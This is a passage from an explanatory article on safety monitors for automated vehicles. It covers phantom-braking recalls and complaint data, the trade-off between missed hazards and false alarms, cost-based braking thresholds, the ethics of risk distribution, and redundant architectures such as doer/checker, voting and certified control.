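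Both recalls concern the automated driving systems, and neither attributes the braking to a separate safety monitor. They show that needless braking by a driverless system can injure people, but not how often an independent monitor would brake needlessly in the same traffic.

### Why a rear-end crash does not prove spurious braking

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB examined Uber's records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents. It reported that 25 were rear-end crashes and that another vehicle sideswiped the test car in eight others. An Uber car hit something in only two cases. One car struck a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, and another hit a parked car after the human monitor steered away from an oncoming vehicle. In the remaining two cases, a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped car.

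A high share of rear-end crashes can mean that a car has few crashes of other kinds. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes per million miles, and in three of them another car hits theirs from behind. An automated car that avoids the other seven but is hit from behind just as often will have only rear-end crashes. Their share rises from 30 to 100 per cent, although the risk of being hit from behind hasn't changed.

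It is better to compare rear-end crashes per mile for automated and human-driven cars on similar streets. Even if the automated cars had the higher rate, false alarms might not be the cause. The automated cars might spend longer waiting at junctions, or slow for real pedestrians earlier than the drivers behind expect. Some might also have been hit after standing at a red light for some time.

If Uber's cars already had the one-second wait before emergency braking at the time of their 25 crashes, needless emergency stops are a less likely explanation for those crashes. But the software could still brake quite hard without triggering the wait.

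To link a crash to spurious braking, an investigator needs to know whether the car was braking, how hard, and what its software was reacting to. The investigator also has to judge whether the hazard was real and whether the following driver would have had enough room if the car had not braked. Rear-end crash statistics contain little of this information. They also leave out some of the harm, such as an injury to a passenger when nobody hits the car, or a crash between two other vehicles when one swerves to avoid the braking car.

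### What complaints can and cannot measure

The number of complaints NHTSA receives depends on how many owners know that others have the same problem. In the Tesla case, the closing document counts 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, when the investigation opened. (The opening document gives 354, and NHTSA doesn't explain the difference.) The agency noted that complaints coincided with recall 21V-846, the opening of the investigation and related media coverage. The recall concerned a different fault in a much smaller group of cars, but it may have prompted owners with cruise-control problems to complain.

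Publicity changes the share of incidents that people report, so even if every complaint is true, a threefold rise in complaints is poor evidence of a threefold rise in spurious braking. A later fall in complaints is equally hard to interpret.

Even with publicity, most incidents never reached NHTSA. Tesla's data contained about 22 incidents for each complaint to the agency, and Tesla's count was probably incomplete too. If each of the 695,000 cars drove 10,000 miles a year for four years, the 25,731 incidents amount to about one per 1.1 million miles. Such a low rate fits poorly with complaints of repeated braking during a single drive. Either a small group of cars accounted for much of the braking, or most owners never reported it. NHTSA's closing table includes a count of 3,547 distinct vehicles. If that covers all the incidents, about one car in 200 had any, and those cars averaged roughly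 seven each.

Drivers can also be wrong about whether the braking had a cause. In the Tesla complaints, they saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, but a car can brake for a vehicle that seems about to enter the lane from the side. A passenger who hadn't noticed the cyclist might describe the braking in Las Vegas as phantom braking.

Recorded video and sensor data provide stronger evidence. In its 2024 request to Tesla, NHTSA referred to 148 clips that an earlier review, apparently Tesla's own, had judged to be false-positive slowdowns. It asked for the speed, duration and deceleration in each. When NHTSA closed the case, it published neither those measurements nor the total number of clips reviewed. The clips therefore confirm that some of the braking was spurious, but not what share.

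## How to weigh missed hazards against false alarms

NHTSA counted needless braking in its investigations, but those counts couldn't show how many real hazards the same cars would have missed if they had braked less readily. To choose a threshold, a developer needs to know how many more false alarms come with each additional hazard detected, and how bad a missed hazard is compared with a false alarm.

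### How the two rates move together

Signal detection theory treats a monitor's evidence as a score that tends to be higher when the danger is real. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless situations and 2 for hazards. The two distributions overlap, so some plastic bags score higher than some pedestrians. The last column of this table is for a better sensor, which raises the average hazard score to 3.

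| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Hit rate with the better sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 50% |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve, while a better sensor gives it a higher curve. At a false-alarm rate of 2.3 per cent, the better sensor catches 84 per cent of hazards instead of 50.

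*Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) measured such a curve on a converted golf cart. The cart's radar located possible obstacles, and its camera confirmed them if enough pixels in that part of the image were edges. The researchers tested this on 159 image patches with an obstacle and 158 without. Some of the counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

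| Share of edge pixels needed to confirm | Obstacles missed | False confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 143 |
| 2.5% | 1 | 80 |
| 5% | 28 | 27 |
| 8% | 29 | 24 |
| 10% | 34 | 24 |
| 15% | 85 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2.5 per cent removed 63 false confirmations and added only one missed obstacle. Raising it again to 5 per cent removed another 53 but added 27 missed obstacles. Akula and colleagues chose 2.5 per cent for the cart because they wanted to miss as little as possible. The cart then braked in all 33 staged sessions with a threat, but also in all three sessions where the object stood safely beside its path.

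Some settings are worse than others however missed hazards are weighed against false alarms. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) added an emergency brake to a learned driving model in a simulator and tried nine settings on recordings of 41 front collisions and 62 runs without incident. One setting braked at least a second before 28 of the collisions and needlessly in 24 of the harmless runs. Another was better on both measures, braking that early before 32 collisions and needlessly in 22 harmless runs. A third braked that early before 36 collisions but needlessly in 38 harmless runs, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm.

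Many of Hiratsuka and colleagues' early false alarms came from cars parked at the kerb, so they narrowed the strip of road that the brake monitored to 1.3 metres on each side of the planned path. The car still caused a collision in 12 scenes, six of which involved an obstacle about 2 metres to the side that entered the strip too late or not at all.

### The probability at which braking is worth it

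Let *p* be the probability that a collision will follow unless the monitor brakes. Each error has a cost relative to the right action:

- $C_{\text{false}}$ is how much worse it is to brake than to carry on when there is no danger.
- $C_{\text{miss}}$ is how much worse it is to carry on than to brake when the danger is real.

Braking is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Carrying on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The monitor should therefore brake when

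$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) derives a rule for collision alarms. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should act when the probability of a collision reaches 1/(1 + r). This threshold is 1 in 11, or 9 per cent, if a miss is 10 times as bad, about 1 per cent if it is 100 times as bad, and about 0.1 per cent if it is 1,000 times as bad. The derivation is not specific to cars, and *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence.

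The harm caused by a missed hazard is only the harm that braking would have prevented, which can be much less than the total harm of the crash. In Tempe, braking within Uber's original jerk limit would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to 35 mph, so the harm from not braking would be the extra harm done by those 4 mph. Uber's software in effect wrongly treated that extra harm as zero.

The rule also requires a probability, but many monitors produce only a score. Motro and colleagues prove that an error in the estimated probability raises the expected cost by at most the error times the sum of the two costs. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 1,000, an error of one percentage point can add up to about 10 to the expected cost, as much as ten false alarms. One of their methods estimates the probability by simulating many random futures and counting the collisions. With 100 simulated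 futures, the smallest estimate above zero is 1 per cent, about ten times the threshold for these costs. The monitor therefore has to simulate more futures as the cost of a miss rises.

### An invented fleet over 10 million miles

The following numbers are invented. A fleet drives 10 million miles and meets 100 emergencies in which only the monitor can prevent a crash.

| | Sensitive setting | Reluctant setting |
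|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 99 | 90 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 10 |
| False brakings | 1,000 | 100 |
| Precision | 9% | 47% |
| Rear-end crashes if 1 false braking in 200 causes one | 5 | 0.5 |
| Rear-end crashes if 1 in 20 causes one | 50 | 5 |

The sensitive setting prevents 9 more misses but causes 900 more false brakings. If 1 false braking in 200 leads to a rear-end crash, the sensitive setting adds 4.5 crashes, and it is better if a miss is more than half as bad as a rear-end crash. If 1 in 20 does, it adds 45 crashes, and a miss has to be more than five times as bad. If a miss and a rear-end crash are equally bad, the sensitive setting is better only when fewer than 1 in 100 false brakings lead to a crash.

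We can also compare a miss directly with a false braking, without assuming a crash rate. Of the 909 extra alarms that the sensitive setting raises, 9 are real and 900 are false, so that setting is better only if a miss is more than 100 times as bad as a false braking. The cost rule gives the same answer, because its threshold at that ratio is about 1 per cent, which is also the share of the extra alarms that are real.

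The precision of the extra alarms therefore matters more for this choice than the precision of all the alarms together. A developer might reject the sensitive setting because precision falls from 47 to 9 per cent, or accept it because it misses 1 emergency instead of 10, but neither comparison shows how many false alarms the setting adds for each extra emergency it catches.

The right balance between missed hazards and false alarms depends heavily on how often false braking causes a rear-end crash, which nobody has measured well. Tesla's 25,731 recorded incidents, with no identified collision, suggest that the rate can be far below 1 in 200 when a car slows by only 10 to 20 mph and a driver is ready to override it. The rate could be much higher for a driverless car that brakes hard to a stop in front of a motorcyclist.

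### Why better driving software makes the monitor's alarms less precise

A monitor is needed only when the main driving software fails. If the software improves, the monitor has fewer real emergencies to catch, but it may brake just as often for harmless objects such as plastic bags and steel plates. The table below shows the invented fleet again as the software improves and the monitor stays the same. The last column assumes 1 rear-end crash per 200 false brakings.

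| Emergencies per 10 million miles | Precision of the sensitive setting | How bad a miss must be, compared with a rear-end crash, to justify the sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 0.5 times |
| 10 | 1% | 5 times |
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 times |

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hazard after a reading equal the odds before it multiplied by how much more likely the reading is with a hazard than without one. Suppose a certain lidar return is 1,000 times more likely when the car is about to crash than when it isn't. If the car is about to crash in one moment out of 10,000, the return raises the probability of a crash to about 9 per cent. If better software reduces that to one in 100,000, the same return raises the probability to only about 1 per cent. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should brake when the probability exceeds about 2 per cent, so it should brake on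 this return with the original software but not with the better software.

The simulation by Terrosi and colleagues has the same pattern. In light traffic, switching to the better driving software barely changed the monitor's false-alarm rate, but the monitor prevented fewer than half as many crashes per kilometre. If we count each simulation step as one chance for an alarm and assume the car always drove at its top speed, false alarms per prevented crash rose from about 13 to about 26. Part of the rise came from the monitor's lower hit rate with the better software.

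Test results can hide the effect, because most tests contain far more hazards than a road does. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, simulated a separate braking channel with its own lidar. The channel braked in 26,276 of 34,663 crossing collisions that braking could have avoided, and braked falsely in 799 of 71,497 cases. In this test, 97 per cent of its interventions were correct. If only one crossing encounter in 10,000 would end in a collision, the same two rates would mean that about 0.7 per cent of interventions were correct.

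A change in the mix of cases can also make a monitor seem to get worse. In the golf-cart test, precision was about 77 per cent by day and 27 per cent in the evening at the same threshold. The shortage of obstacles in the evening sample is enough to explain the drop. The percentages Akula and colleagues report imply that 145 of the 225 daytime patches contained an obstacle, compared with only 14 of the 92 evening ones, and the camera falsely confirmed about half of the empty patches in both groups. They attribute the drop to street lighting and reflective surfaces, but because they chose the patches partly by their share of edges, the sample can't show whether street lighting also causes more false alarms on the road.

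A lower base rate doesn't by itself justify raising the monitor's threshold with every software update. The rate is an estimate, usually from tests of the new version or experience with the old one, and an update can introduce a fault that neither revealed, which is partly why the car has a monitor. Terrosi and colleagues also found that anyone who assumed the monitor's hit rate was unchanged after the driving software improved would have underestimated the monitored car's crash rate by 39 per cent.

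### What belongs in the costs

Speed and the type of road user largely determine how bad a collision is. Popov and colleagues set the threshold between minor and serious accidents at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), because severe injuries become likely above that speed when two cars collide. That threshold would be far too high for pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that slowing a car from 50 to 30 kilometres per hour can mean that a pedestrian is mildly injured rather than killed.

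Governments compare deaths with injuries when they decide whether a safer road is worth the money. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at about 13 million dollars in 2023. It counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death, a serious one as 0.105 and a critical one as 0.593. On that scale, a serious injury is 35 times as bad as a minor one. If the invented fleet's misses seriously injure pedestrians and its rear-end crashes cause minor injuries, the sensitive setting is better even at 1 crash per 20 false brakings. The reluctant setting is better even at 1 crash per 200 if the misses are bumps at parking speed and the rear-end crashes seriously injure motorcyclists.

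These values come mostly from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk, so they are an awkward fit for the driver or cyclist behind, who never agreed to share the road with a car that brakes for false alarms. A developer can also leave these people out of the calculation without noticing. In the main test by Hiratsuka and colleagues, emergency braking cut the scenes in which the car caused a collision from 35 to 12 out of 150, but raised the scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind from 15 to 25. Under the scoring system, being hit from behind counted as the other vehicle's fault, and the car lost no points for the collision itself. The researchers acknowledge that this rewarded their cautious braking and that the same behaviour would be a severe hazard on a real road. If every collision counts equally, the brake still prevented more than it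 added, though the researchers had tuned it on the same 150 scenes.

Lost trust also counts against false alarms, because people may switch off a monitor they don't trust. Jones describes the same trade-off for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, where earlier alerts give the driver more time but frequent unnecessary ones reduce trust. In the invented fleet, the sensitive setting catches 99 emergencies. If more than one owner in eleven turned it off, it would catch fewer than 90, and the reluctant setting would be better even if false braking never hurt anyone. In a robotaxi, the engineers decide whether to switch the monitor off, and Uber partly did so with its one-second wait.

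Some false alarms probably reduce trust more than others. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms that a driver can't connect to anything from unnecessary ones, where the algorithm detects a hazard in a situation that the driver considers safe. A false-alarm rate counts both equally, although a passenger can understand braking for a pedestrian who then stops at the kerb but not braking on an empty road.

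### Why one threshold is a poor choice

A monitor with a single threshold weighs missed hazards against false alarms by the same ratio in every situation. The next table gives invented values for the harm from each error in four situations, in units of one needless stop on an empty street.

| Situation | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Brake when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
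| Residential street, possible child, nobody behind | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| The same street, cyclist close behind | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| Highway, possible stopped truck, nobody behind | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Highway, possible scrap of tyre, truck close behind | 20 | 500 | 96% |

A monitor that brakes only when the chance of a collision exceeds 1 per cent, whatever the situation, would not brake for a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting a child, even with no vehicle behind the car, but would brake hard to avoid a scrap of tyre, even with a truck behind.

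Higher speed makes both false braking and missed hazards more dangerous, so speed alone can't determine where the threshold should be. Popov and colleagues calculated the effect of a car overlooking one hazard in 1,000 in only one kind of driving. The probability of a serious accident was highest when this happened in fast driving between intersections, followed by fast driving through them. In slow driving, where their model allows only minor accidents, overlooking hazards did more harm at intersections than between them. They conclude that developers should improve perception for fast, free driving first. Their model covers only collisions between cars that start with a real hazard, so it leaves out pedestrians and crashes caused by false alarms. Slow city streets would matter more if the model included pedestrians.

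Varying the threshold has drawbacks too. The monitor needs rear sensors and more software to detect whether someone is close behind, and Cruise's cars sometimes braked because they had misjudged this. Every added condition also makes the monitor harder to verify, and monitors are used largely because they are simple. A few broad categories, such as whether the car is moving fast or slowly and whether the road behind it is clear, would provide much of the benefit with little added complexity.

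### Who should bear the risk

Changing the monitor's threshold shifts who is harmed, because missed hazards mostly hurt the car's passengers and people ahead of it, while false alarms mostly hurt the passengers and people behind it. Developers who agreed on every number could therefore still disagree about where to set the threshold.

One position is to minimise total expected harm. The cost rule does this if its costs include harm to everyone. In the invented fleet, with equally severe crashes and a rate of 1 in 200, it favours the sensitive setting, because 9 is more than 4.5. Critics object that a total does not show who is harmed, so a company could protect pedestrians by putting motorcyclists at risk, as long as total harm fell. Defenders reply that most people are sometimes ahead of such a car and sometimes behind it, so minimising the total also minimises nearly everyone's lifetime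 risk. That reply is weaker for motorcyclists and cyclists, who spend much more time than others behind such cars, where false braking does the most harm.

Others would give priority to people outside the car, since its passengers chose the ride and benefit from it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a related view in 2017, when it ruled that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. On this view, a passenger's discomfort should count for very little against a pedestrian's life, so the monitor should brake readily when the road behind is clear. But the priority doesn't help when braking for a pedestrian ahead endangers a motorcyclist behind, because both are outside the car. Extending it to whoever has the least protection doesn't help either, because both have little, so the decision still depends on the probability and severity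 of each harm.

A stricter view requires that no group be worse off than it would be with human drivers. Under this rule the sensitive setting would be unacceptable if it exposed motorcyclists to more crashes than they have now, however many pedestrians it saved. One small group could therefore block a large gain for everyone else. The rule also depends on how people are grouped, and it is hard to check. If motorcyclists hit the fleet's cars once in 10 million miles, the fleet would need to drive around 100 million miles before a doubling of that rate could be clearly distinguished from chance. The best reply to these objections is that the rule works better as a demand on engineers than as a veto. A company that finds motorcyclists worse off has more reason to look for a way to brake differently when one is close behind than a company that looks only at the total.

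The last position treats a high false-alarm rate as a safety defect in itself, even before anyone is hurt. False alarms can cause injuries on real roads, as the Zoox crashes that injured motorcyclists show. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) describes a car with constant false detections as potentially "functionally useless, but never unsafe", but its simplified model assumes that the car brakes for stationary objects and never has traffic behind it. A better objection is that the false-alarm rate doesn't measure harm. A thousand gentle slowdowns on empty roads may do less damage than one emergency stop in front of a truck. A strict limit on false alarms alone would also push manufacturers towards settings that miss more pedestrians. Supporters can answer that false alarms are common enough to count within months, while the crashes they cause may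 take years to appear. A limit can then serve as an early warning, provided that it gives more weight to harder braking and comes with an equally firm limit on misses.

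## What makes a monitor independent

Moving a monitor's threshold reduces missed hazards only by adding false alarms, or the reverse. A second channel, with its own sensing and judgement and the ability to stop the car, can catch hazards that the first one misses at the same threshold. It helps less the more often both channels miss the same hazard.

### The arithmetic of two channels

Suppose the main driving software and the monitor each miss 1 hazard in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard 1 time in a million. Now suppose 5 per cent of each system's misses have a shared cause, such as glare in a camera that both use. Shared causes alone then make both systems miss 5 per cent of 1 in 1,000 hazards, or 1 in 20,000. Coincidences between their other misses add less than 1 in a million.

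| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 hazard in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

If the channels share 5 per cent of their misses, halving those shared misses would nearly halve the joint misses, but halving the rest would barely change them.

Two channels that share no parts can also fail together, because the same situations are hard for both. Suppose 1 hazard in 100 occurs in dense fog, and each channel misses 5 per cent of the hazards in fog and 0.05 per cent of the rest. Each channel then misses about 1 hazard in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both channels miss about 1 hazard in 40,000, compared with about 1 in 1,000,000 if their misses were independent overall.

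The calculation must also include false alarms. The next table is based on the assumptions that each channel raises a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 harmless situations, and that 5 per cent of misses and 5 per cent of false alarms have a common cause.

| The car brakes when | Misses per million hazards | False alarms per million harmless situations |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel objects | 1,000 | 1,000 |
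| Either of two channels objects | 51 | 1,949 |
| Both of two channels object | 1,949 | 51 |
| At least two of three channels object | 53 | 53 |

Braking when either channel detects a hazard cuts misses by about 95 per cent but nearly doubles false alarms. Braking only when both detect one reduces false alarms but increases misses. Majority voting among three channels is appealing because it reduces both errors, but it requires a third channel and works most easily for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to brake.

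### A driver and a checker

In a *doer/checker* design, the main driving software (the doer) proposes what to do and a simpler monitor (the checker) can veto it. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, describe a typical version:

1. The doer plans a trajectory, the path and speeds for the next few seconds.
2. The monitor processes sensor data with its own software and maps the free space, the area where the car can drive without hitting anything.
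3. The checker tests whether the whole trajectory lies inside that free space.
4. If it does, the checker passes the trajectory on to the steering and brakes. If not, it withholds it.

The doer, which drives the vehicle, can be as complicated as its developers like, because safety is meant to depend on the checker that monitors it, the checker's sensors and the brakes. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Safety Shell* that some checkers rely on what the doer detects, so they miss the same hazards it does.

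Aircraft have used a similar arrangement for decades. The Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a simpler one, based on the 747's, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that the idea transfers badly to cars. A simpler controller is a real safeguard in an aircraft because the controller is the hard part to get right. The hard part in a car is interpreting the sensor data, which a checker also has to do.

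### A fallback driver, and who wins a conflict

A veto leaves the car without a driver, so most designs add a fallback, sometimes just emergency braking. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues compared four designs for a highway pilot, an automated driving system for highways, in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Three of the designs have a checker and a separate fallback driver.

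In the version called channel-wise doer/checker/fallback, the main system plans the journey while the fallback driver continuously plans a safe stop. A monitor checks both plans against its own model of the surroundings. Two identical decision modules then rank the commands:

1. They follow the main system if the monitor approves its plan.
2. Otherwise they follow the fallback driver, if the monitor approves that plan.
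3. If the monitor rejects both or stops responding, the car performs a stop that the system stored in advance.

The fallback driver's brake command has no effect while the main system passes the monitor's checks. A simpler ranking would always follow the channel that commands the hardest braking, but then the car would brake for every channel's false alarms. The decision modules must be reliable under any ranking, so engineers keep them simple enough to verify and install two in case one fails.

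The other two versions differ in what they check. A layer-wise design gives the main system and the fallback driver separate checkers, so one broken checker can't wrongly approve both. AD-EYE, an academic design, has a supervisor that sets limits for the main system, but nothing checks the fallback driver's path.

### Three channels and a vote

The fourth design has three complete driving systems and two identical voters. If at least two systems propose similar trajectories, the voters choose one of those. If all three differ, the car performs the stored stop. If two systems have stopped sending output, the voters use the remaining one.

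Voting does not require any single channel to be simple or trustworthy on its own, but it does require a majority to be right. If two of three channels fail in the same way, they outvote the correct one, and a channel driving alone has no other channel to check it. Three identical copies would protect against a broken computer but would all repeat the same software error, so developers make the copies different. Different copies can disagree even when none is broken. For example, one might pass a slow truck on the left while another stays behind it, and both plans could be safe.

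### Making the driver prove its plan is safe

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to catch most real hazards. They argue that a conventional monitor can't do all three at once. For example, a simple monitor might brake when 10 per cent of the lidar points in the lane are dangerously close. Heavy snow could trigger it, yet it could miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the lane. Software that recognises snow would help with both problems but would make the monitor harder to verify.

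Their alternative, *certified control*, leaves that work to the main driving software. For every action it proposes, the software has to submit a certificate containing the action and selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings digitally, so the software can choose among them but can't invent any. The monitor only checks the evidence, which is much easier than finding it.

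To drive straight on, for example, the software submits lidar points from the lane ahead. Each point is evidence of a clear line from the sensor to wherever the pulse was reflected. The monitor checks three things:

- No point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- The points reach the left, right, top and bottom edges of the lane's cross-section.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are small enough.

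If all three hold, no object both wider and taller than the largest gaps can be within the stopping distance. The software may leave out snowflakes, because enough points usually remain around them. Leaving out a real obstacle creates a gap, so the monitor rejects the certificate.

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car. They used confetti to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough clear road behind the confetti. They then altered the software so that it wrongly discarded plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the monitor did not let the car proceed. The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the controller and its libraries together have 2,162. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code does what it should.

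They proved something narrower than "the car won't hit anything". A tall but very thin object can fit between the lidar points, and a paper bag leaves the same gap as a rock. The lidar still has to be trusted. A bug in the main software can also produce a bad certificate for a safe action, which makes the car stop needlessly. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, treat such interventions as affecting performance but not safety. The crashes in which motorcyclists hit Zoox's test cars are evidence against that, and Jackson and colleagues concede that the problem is more serious where an intervention is itself risky.

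### What has to be separate

"Independent" can refer to at least five things, and each protects against different failures.

| What is separate | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A dirty, blinded or broken sensor | Weather that degrades several kinds of sensor |
| Software | A programming error or an overzealous filter in one channel | A wrong assumption in a specification that both follow |
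| Training data | Objects missing from or mislabelled in one collection | Objects so rare that neither collection has them |
| Computer and power supply | A crash, overheating or loss of power | A software error present on both computers |
| Development team | One team's misunderstandings and habits | Instructions that both teams receive |

Uber's software treated pedestrians away from a crosswalk as if they did not intend to cross. A second computer running the same program would have made the same mistake, and a second team might have repeated it if its requirements had included this assumption.

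A monitor can also be separated from the main driving software to different degrees. Bansal and colleagues list three options: running the monitor on a different computer, on different processor cores in the same computer, or under a hypervisor, which divides one computer into virtual machines. Any of these can keep the monitor running when the main software crashes, but only a different computer helps if the machine itself breaks. That computer needs its own power supply to survive an electrical fault.

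Separate teams help less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two driving channels are or how far their unknown weaknesses overlap. The 5 per cent in the arithmetic above is therefore an assumption, and a developer can't look up the true value.

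### How further training weakened a separate monitor

Terrosi and colleagues simulated a monitor that was separate from the driving software in most of these ways. The two shared neither sensors nor training data, yet the monitor's hit rate in light traffic fell when the driving software improved.

The researchers saved the driving software at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 trips. They then replayed the trips with the monitor to find out which crashes it would have prevented. The table compares the second stage with the fifth.

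| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four kinds of traffic, training made the software safer on its own but made the car with the monitor slightly more dangerous. The software had learned to handle many of the situations that the monitor already handled well.

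This doesn't always happen. Between the first and second stages, the software's own crash rate in light traffic fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per kilometre while the monitor's hit rate stayed at 76 per cent, so the monitored car's crash rate nearly halved. Still, Terrosi and colleagues conclude that the software and monitor need to be tested together after every change to the learned part, which removes much of the saving that a simple monitor was meant to bring.

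### The Florence comparison of four designs

Drago and colleagues compared their four designs with a mathematical model of how parts fail over time. In the model, each complex part, such as a driving channel or a monitor, fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and each simple part, such as a voter, once in a million. In the baseline, 12.5 per cent of the complex parts' failures have a common cause. When a complex part fails, it produces no output 70 per cent of the time and wrong output the other 30. The stored stop works 85 per cent of the time.

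Over periods of up to 35,000 hours, the layer-wise design was the least likely to reach a dangerous state, followed by the channel-wise design. The voting design kept the car running longest, as long as healthy channels rarely disagreed. When they disagreed once in 10,000 hours, it became the least safe design and the quickest to stop working. This is because each disagreement triggers the stored stop, which fails 15 per cent of the time. Even with nothing broken, disagreements therefore lead to a dangerous state about once in 67,000 hours.

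The ranking changed when the researchers ran the model until every car had stopped or reached a dangerous state. AD-EYE and the channel-wise design were then the most likely to end safely, because they stop the car soon after a failure. The layer-wise design and the voting design with few disagreements keep driving with fewer working parts, so they are more exposed to the next failure. But the model doesn't include repairs, and 35,000 hours is about 12 years of driving eight hours a day. If an operator fixed each fault at the depot, a design that keeps driving would bring more of its benefit and less of its danger.

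In the Florence model, changing the share of common-cause failures made almost no difference to how many cars ended safely. Failures in the model are permanent, so separate ones accumulate until they have the same effect as a shared one. This result doesn't contradict the two-channel arithmetic, which concerns two channels facing one hazard at the same moment.

The failure rates are preliminary estimates that the researchers agreed on with an industry working group, and nobody has checked the results against real vehicles. Two of the five researchers work for TTTech Auto, which supplies safety software to carmakers. The comparison is most useful for understanding why each design fails, and is little help in estimating how often a real car would fail.

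### When the channels disagree

The monitor's model of the road is usually cruder than the main software's. If it represents a parked car as half a metre too wide, it can reject a safe path. Mehmed and colleagues, two of whom also worked for TTTech companies, remove this kind of false alarm by making the monitor send its free space to the doer before the doer plans. The doer then plans only within the area that both classify as free, so the checker won't reject its trajectory for leaving the monitor's free space.

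They proved with a model-checking program that this design raises no false positives. Building the model took an expert less than a month, and a laptop verifies it in seconds. The proof has conditions, though:

- Only one of the three parts (the doer, the monitor's sensing and the checker) fails at a time.
- A failed checker passes nothing on, and never passes on a wrong command.
- Missed hazards are outside its scope.

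The first condition rules out all common-cause failures. "False positive" here means only that the checker rejects a safe plan. If the monitor detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the doer still has to steer around that location or slow down. Passengers may experience the slowdown as phantom braking, although a planned one is usually gentler than an emergency stop.

Hanselaar and colleagues compared this merged design in simulation with others, including their own Safety Shell. The Safety Shell has two or three complete driving channels. An arbiter checks every channel's plan against every channel's picture of the road and calculates how many seconds remain before emergency braking would come too late. If the current plan looks dangerous, the arbiter waits before switching. In the tests, it considered the second channel when 1.5 seconds remained and the third at 1.0 second, then braked in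 an emergency at 0.4 seconds if no channel had a safe plan.

Unlike Uber's one-second delay, this wait ends while emergency braking would still work, although the Safety Shell can't recover time lost to late detection.

The researchers planted faults in one or two channels and ran the scenarios at speeds from 8 to 25 metres per second. These are some of the results:

| Design | Collisions when the first two channels miss the same object | Trips completed when only the first channel misses it | Average peak braking for a phantom pedestrian in the lane |
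|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 0% | Not tested |
| Doer/checker | 100% | 0% | 8 m/s² |
| Doer/checker with merged free space | 100% | 100% | 0.6 m/s² |
| One driver, two separate checks | 0% | 50% | 8 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 100% | 100% | 0.2 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0.2 m/s² |

Every design with a second channel avoided the collision when only the first channel missed the object, but every two-channel design crashed every time when the second channel had the same fault. The three-channel designs avoided all these collisions, but this follows from the set-up because the researchers never gave the third channel the fault. Apart from the planted faults, every channel perceived the road perfectly and predicted movement accurately three seconds ahead.

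The last column shows that the car's reaction to the same phantom ranged across the tests from an emergency stop to almost nothing, depending on how the design handled the disagreement. Hanselaar and colleagues warn that on a crowded street the channels might reject one another's plans until the car can't move, a problem the researchers had not yet studied.

### What companies say they use

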